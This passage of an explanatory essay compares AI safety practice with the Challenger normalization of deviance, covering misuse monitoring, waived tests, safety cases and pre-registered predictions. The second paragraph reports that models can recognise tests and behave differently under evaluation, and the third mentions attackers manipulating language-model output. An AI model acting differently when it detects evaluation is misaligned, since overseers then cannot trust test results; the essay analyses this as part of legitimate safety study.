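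Engineers could also measure the damage to a burned O-ring after nearly every flight. An AI model can do harm without leaving such evidence, for example if someone uses its advice on a computer that the company cannot see. In other ways AI companies have better evidence than Marshall did, since they can record what a model writes and does. OpenAI monitors its most capable models in nearly all uses and investigates suspicious patterns across accounts after release. But someone has to recognize misuse in these records, whereas engineers could measure the depth of a burn directly.

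A waived test may also have been a poor one. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses among the limits of its standard evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Skipping a test that a model can recognize may reduce safety very little. The shuttle's leak check was also a flawed test. A company with good reason to distrust a test should replace it or record why it has dropped it. If the company waives the test each time instead, the test remains an official requirement, and outsiders may assume it provides protection.

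Security researchers have already applied the normalization of deviance to AI, mostly to how people use the models. Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) that companies increasingly trust the output of language models even though attackers can manipulate it, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison took up the argument and predicted a disaster like Challenger involving AI agents that write and run code. Their examples fit Vaughan's meaning fairly well, because people get used to technology that does not behave as they expected. The examples do not show that AI companies are waiving their own safety reviews.

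There seems to be no well-known published case against the analogy, but OpenAI has given a reason to limit it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. It warns that such safety arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

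Deviance in Vaughan's sense requires a prediction to depart from. AI developers often cannot predict how a new model will behave, so there may be no clear expectation for it to violate. If a company wrote down a limit or a prediction before the test, an auditor can see whether its standard is slipping. Without that record, almost any result can appear to be what the company expected.
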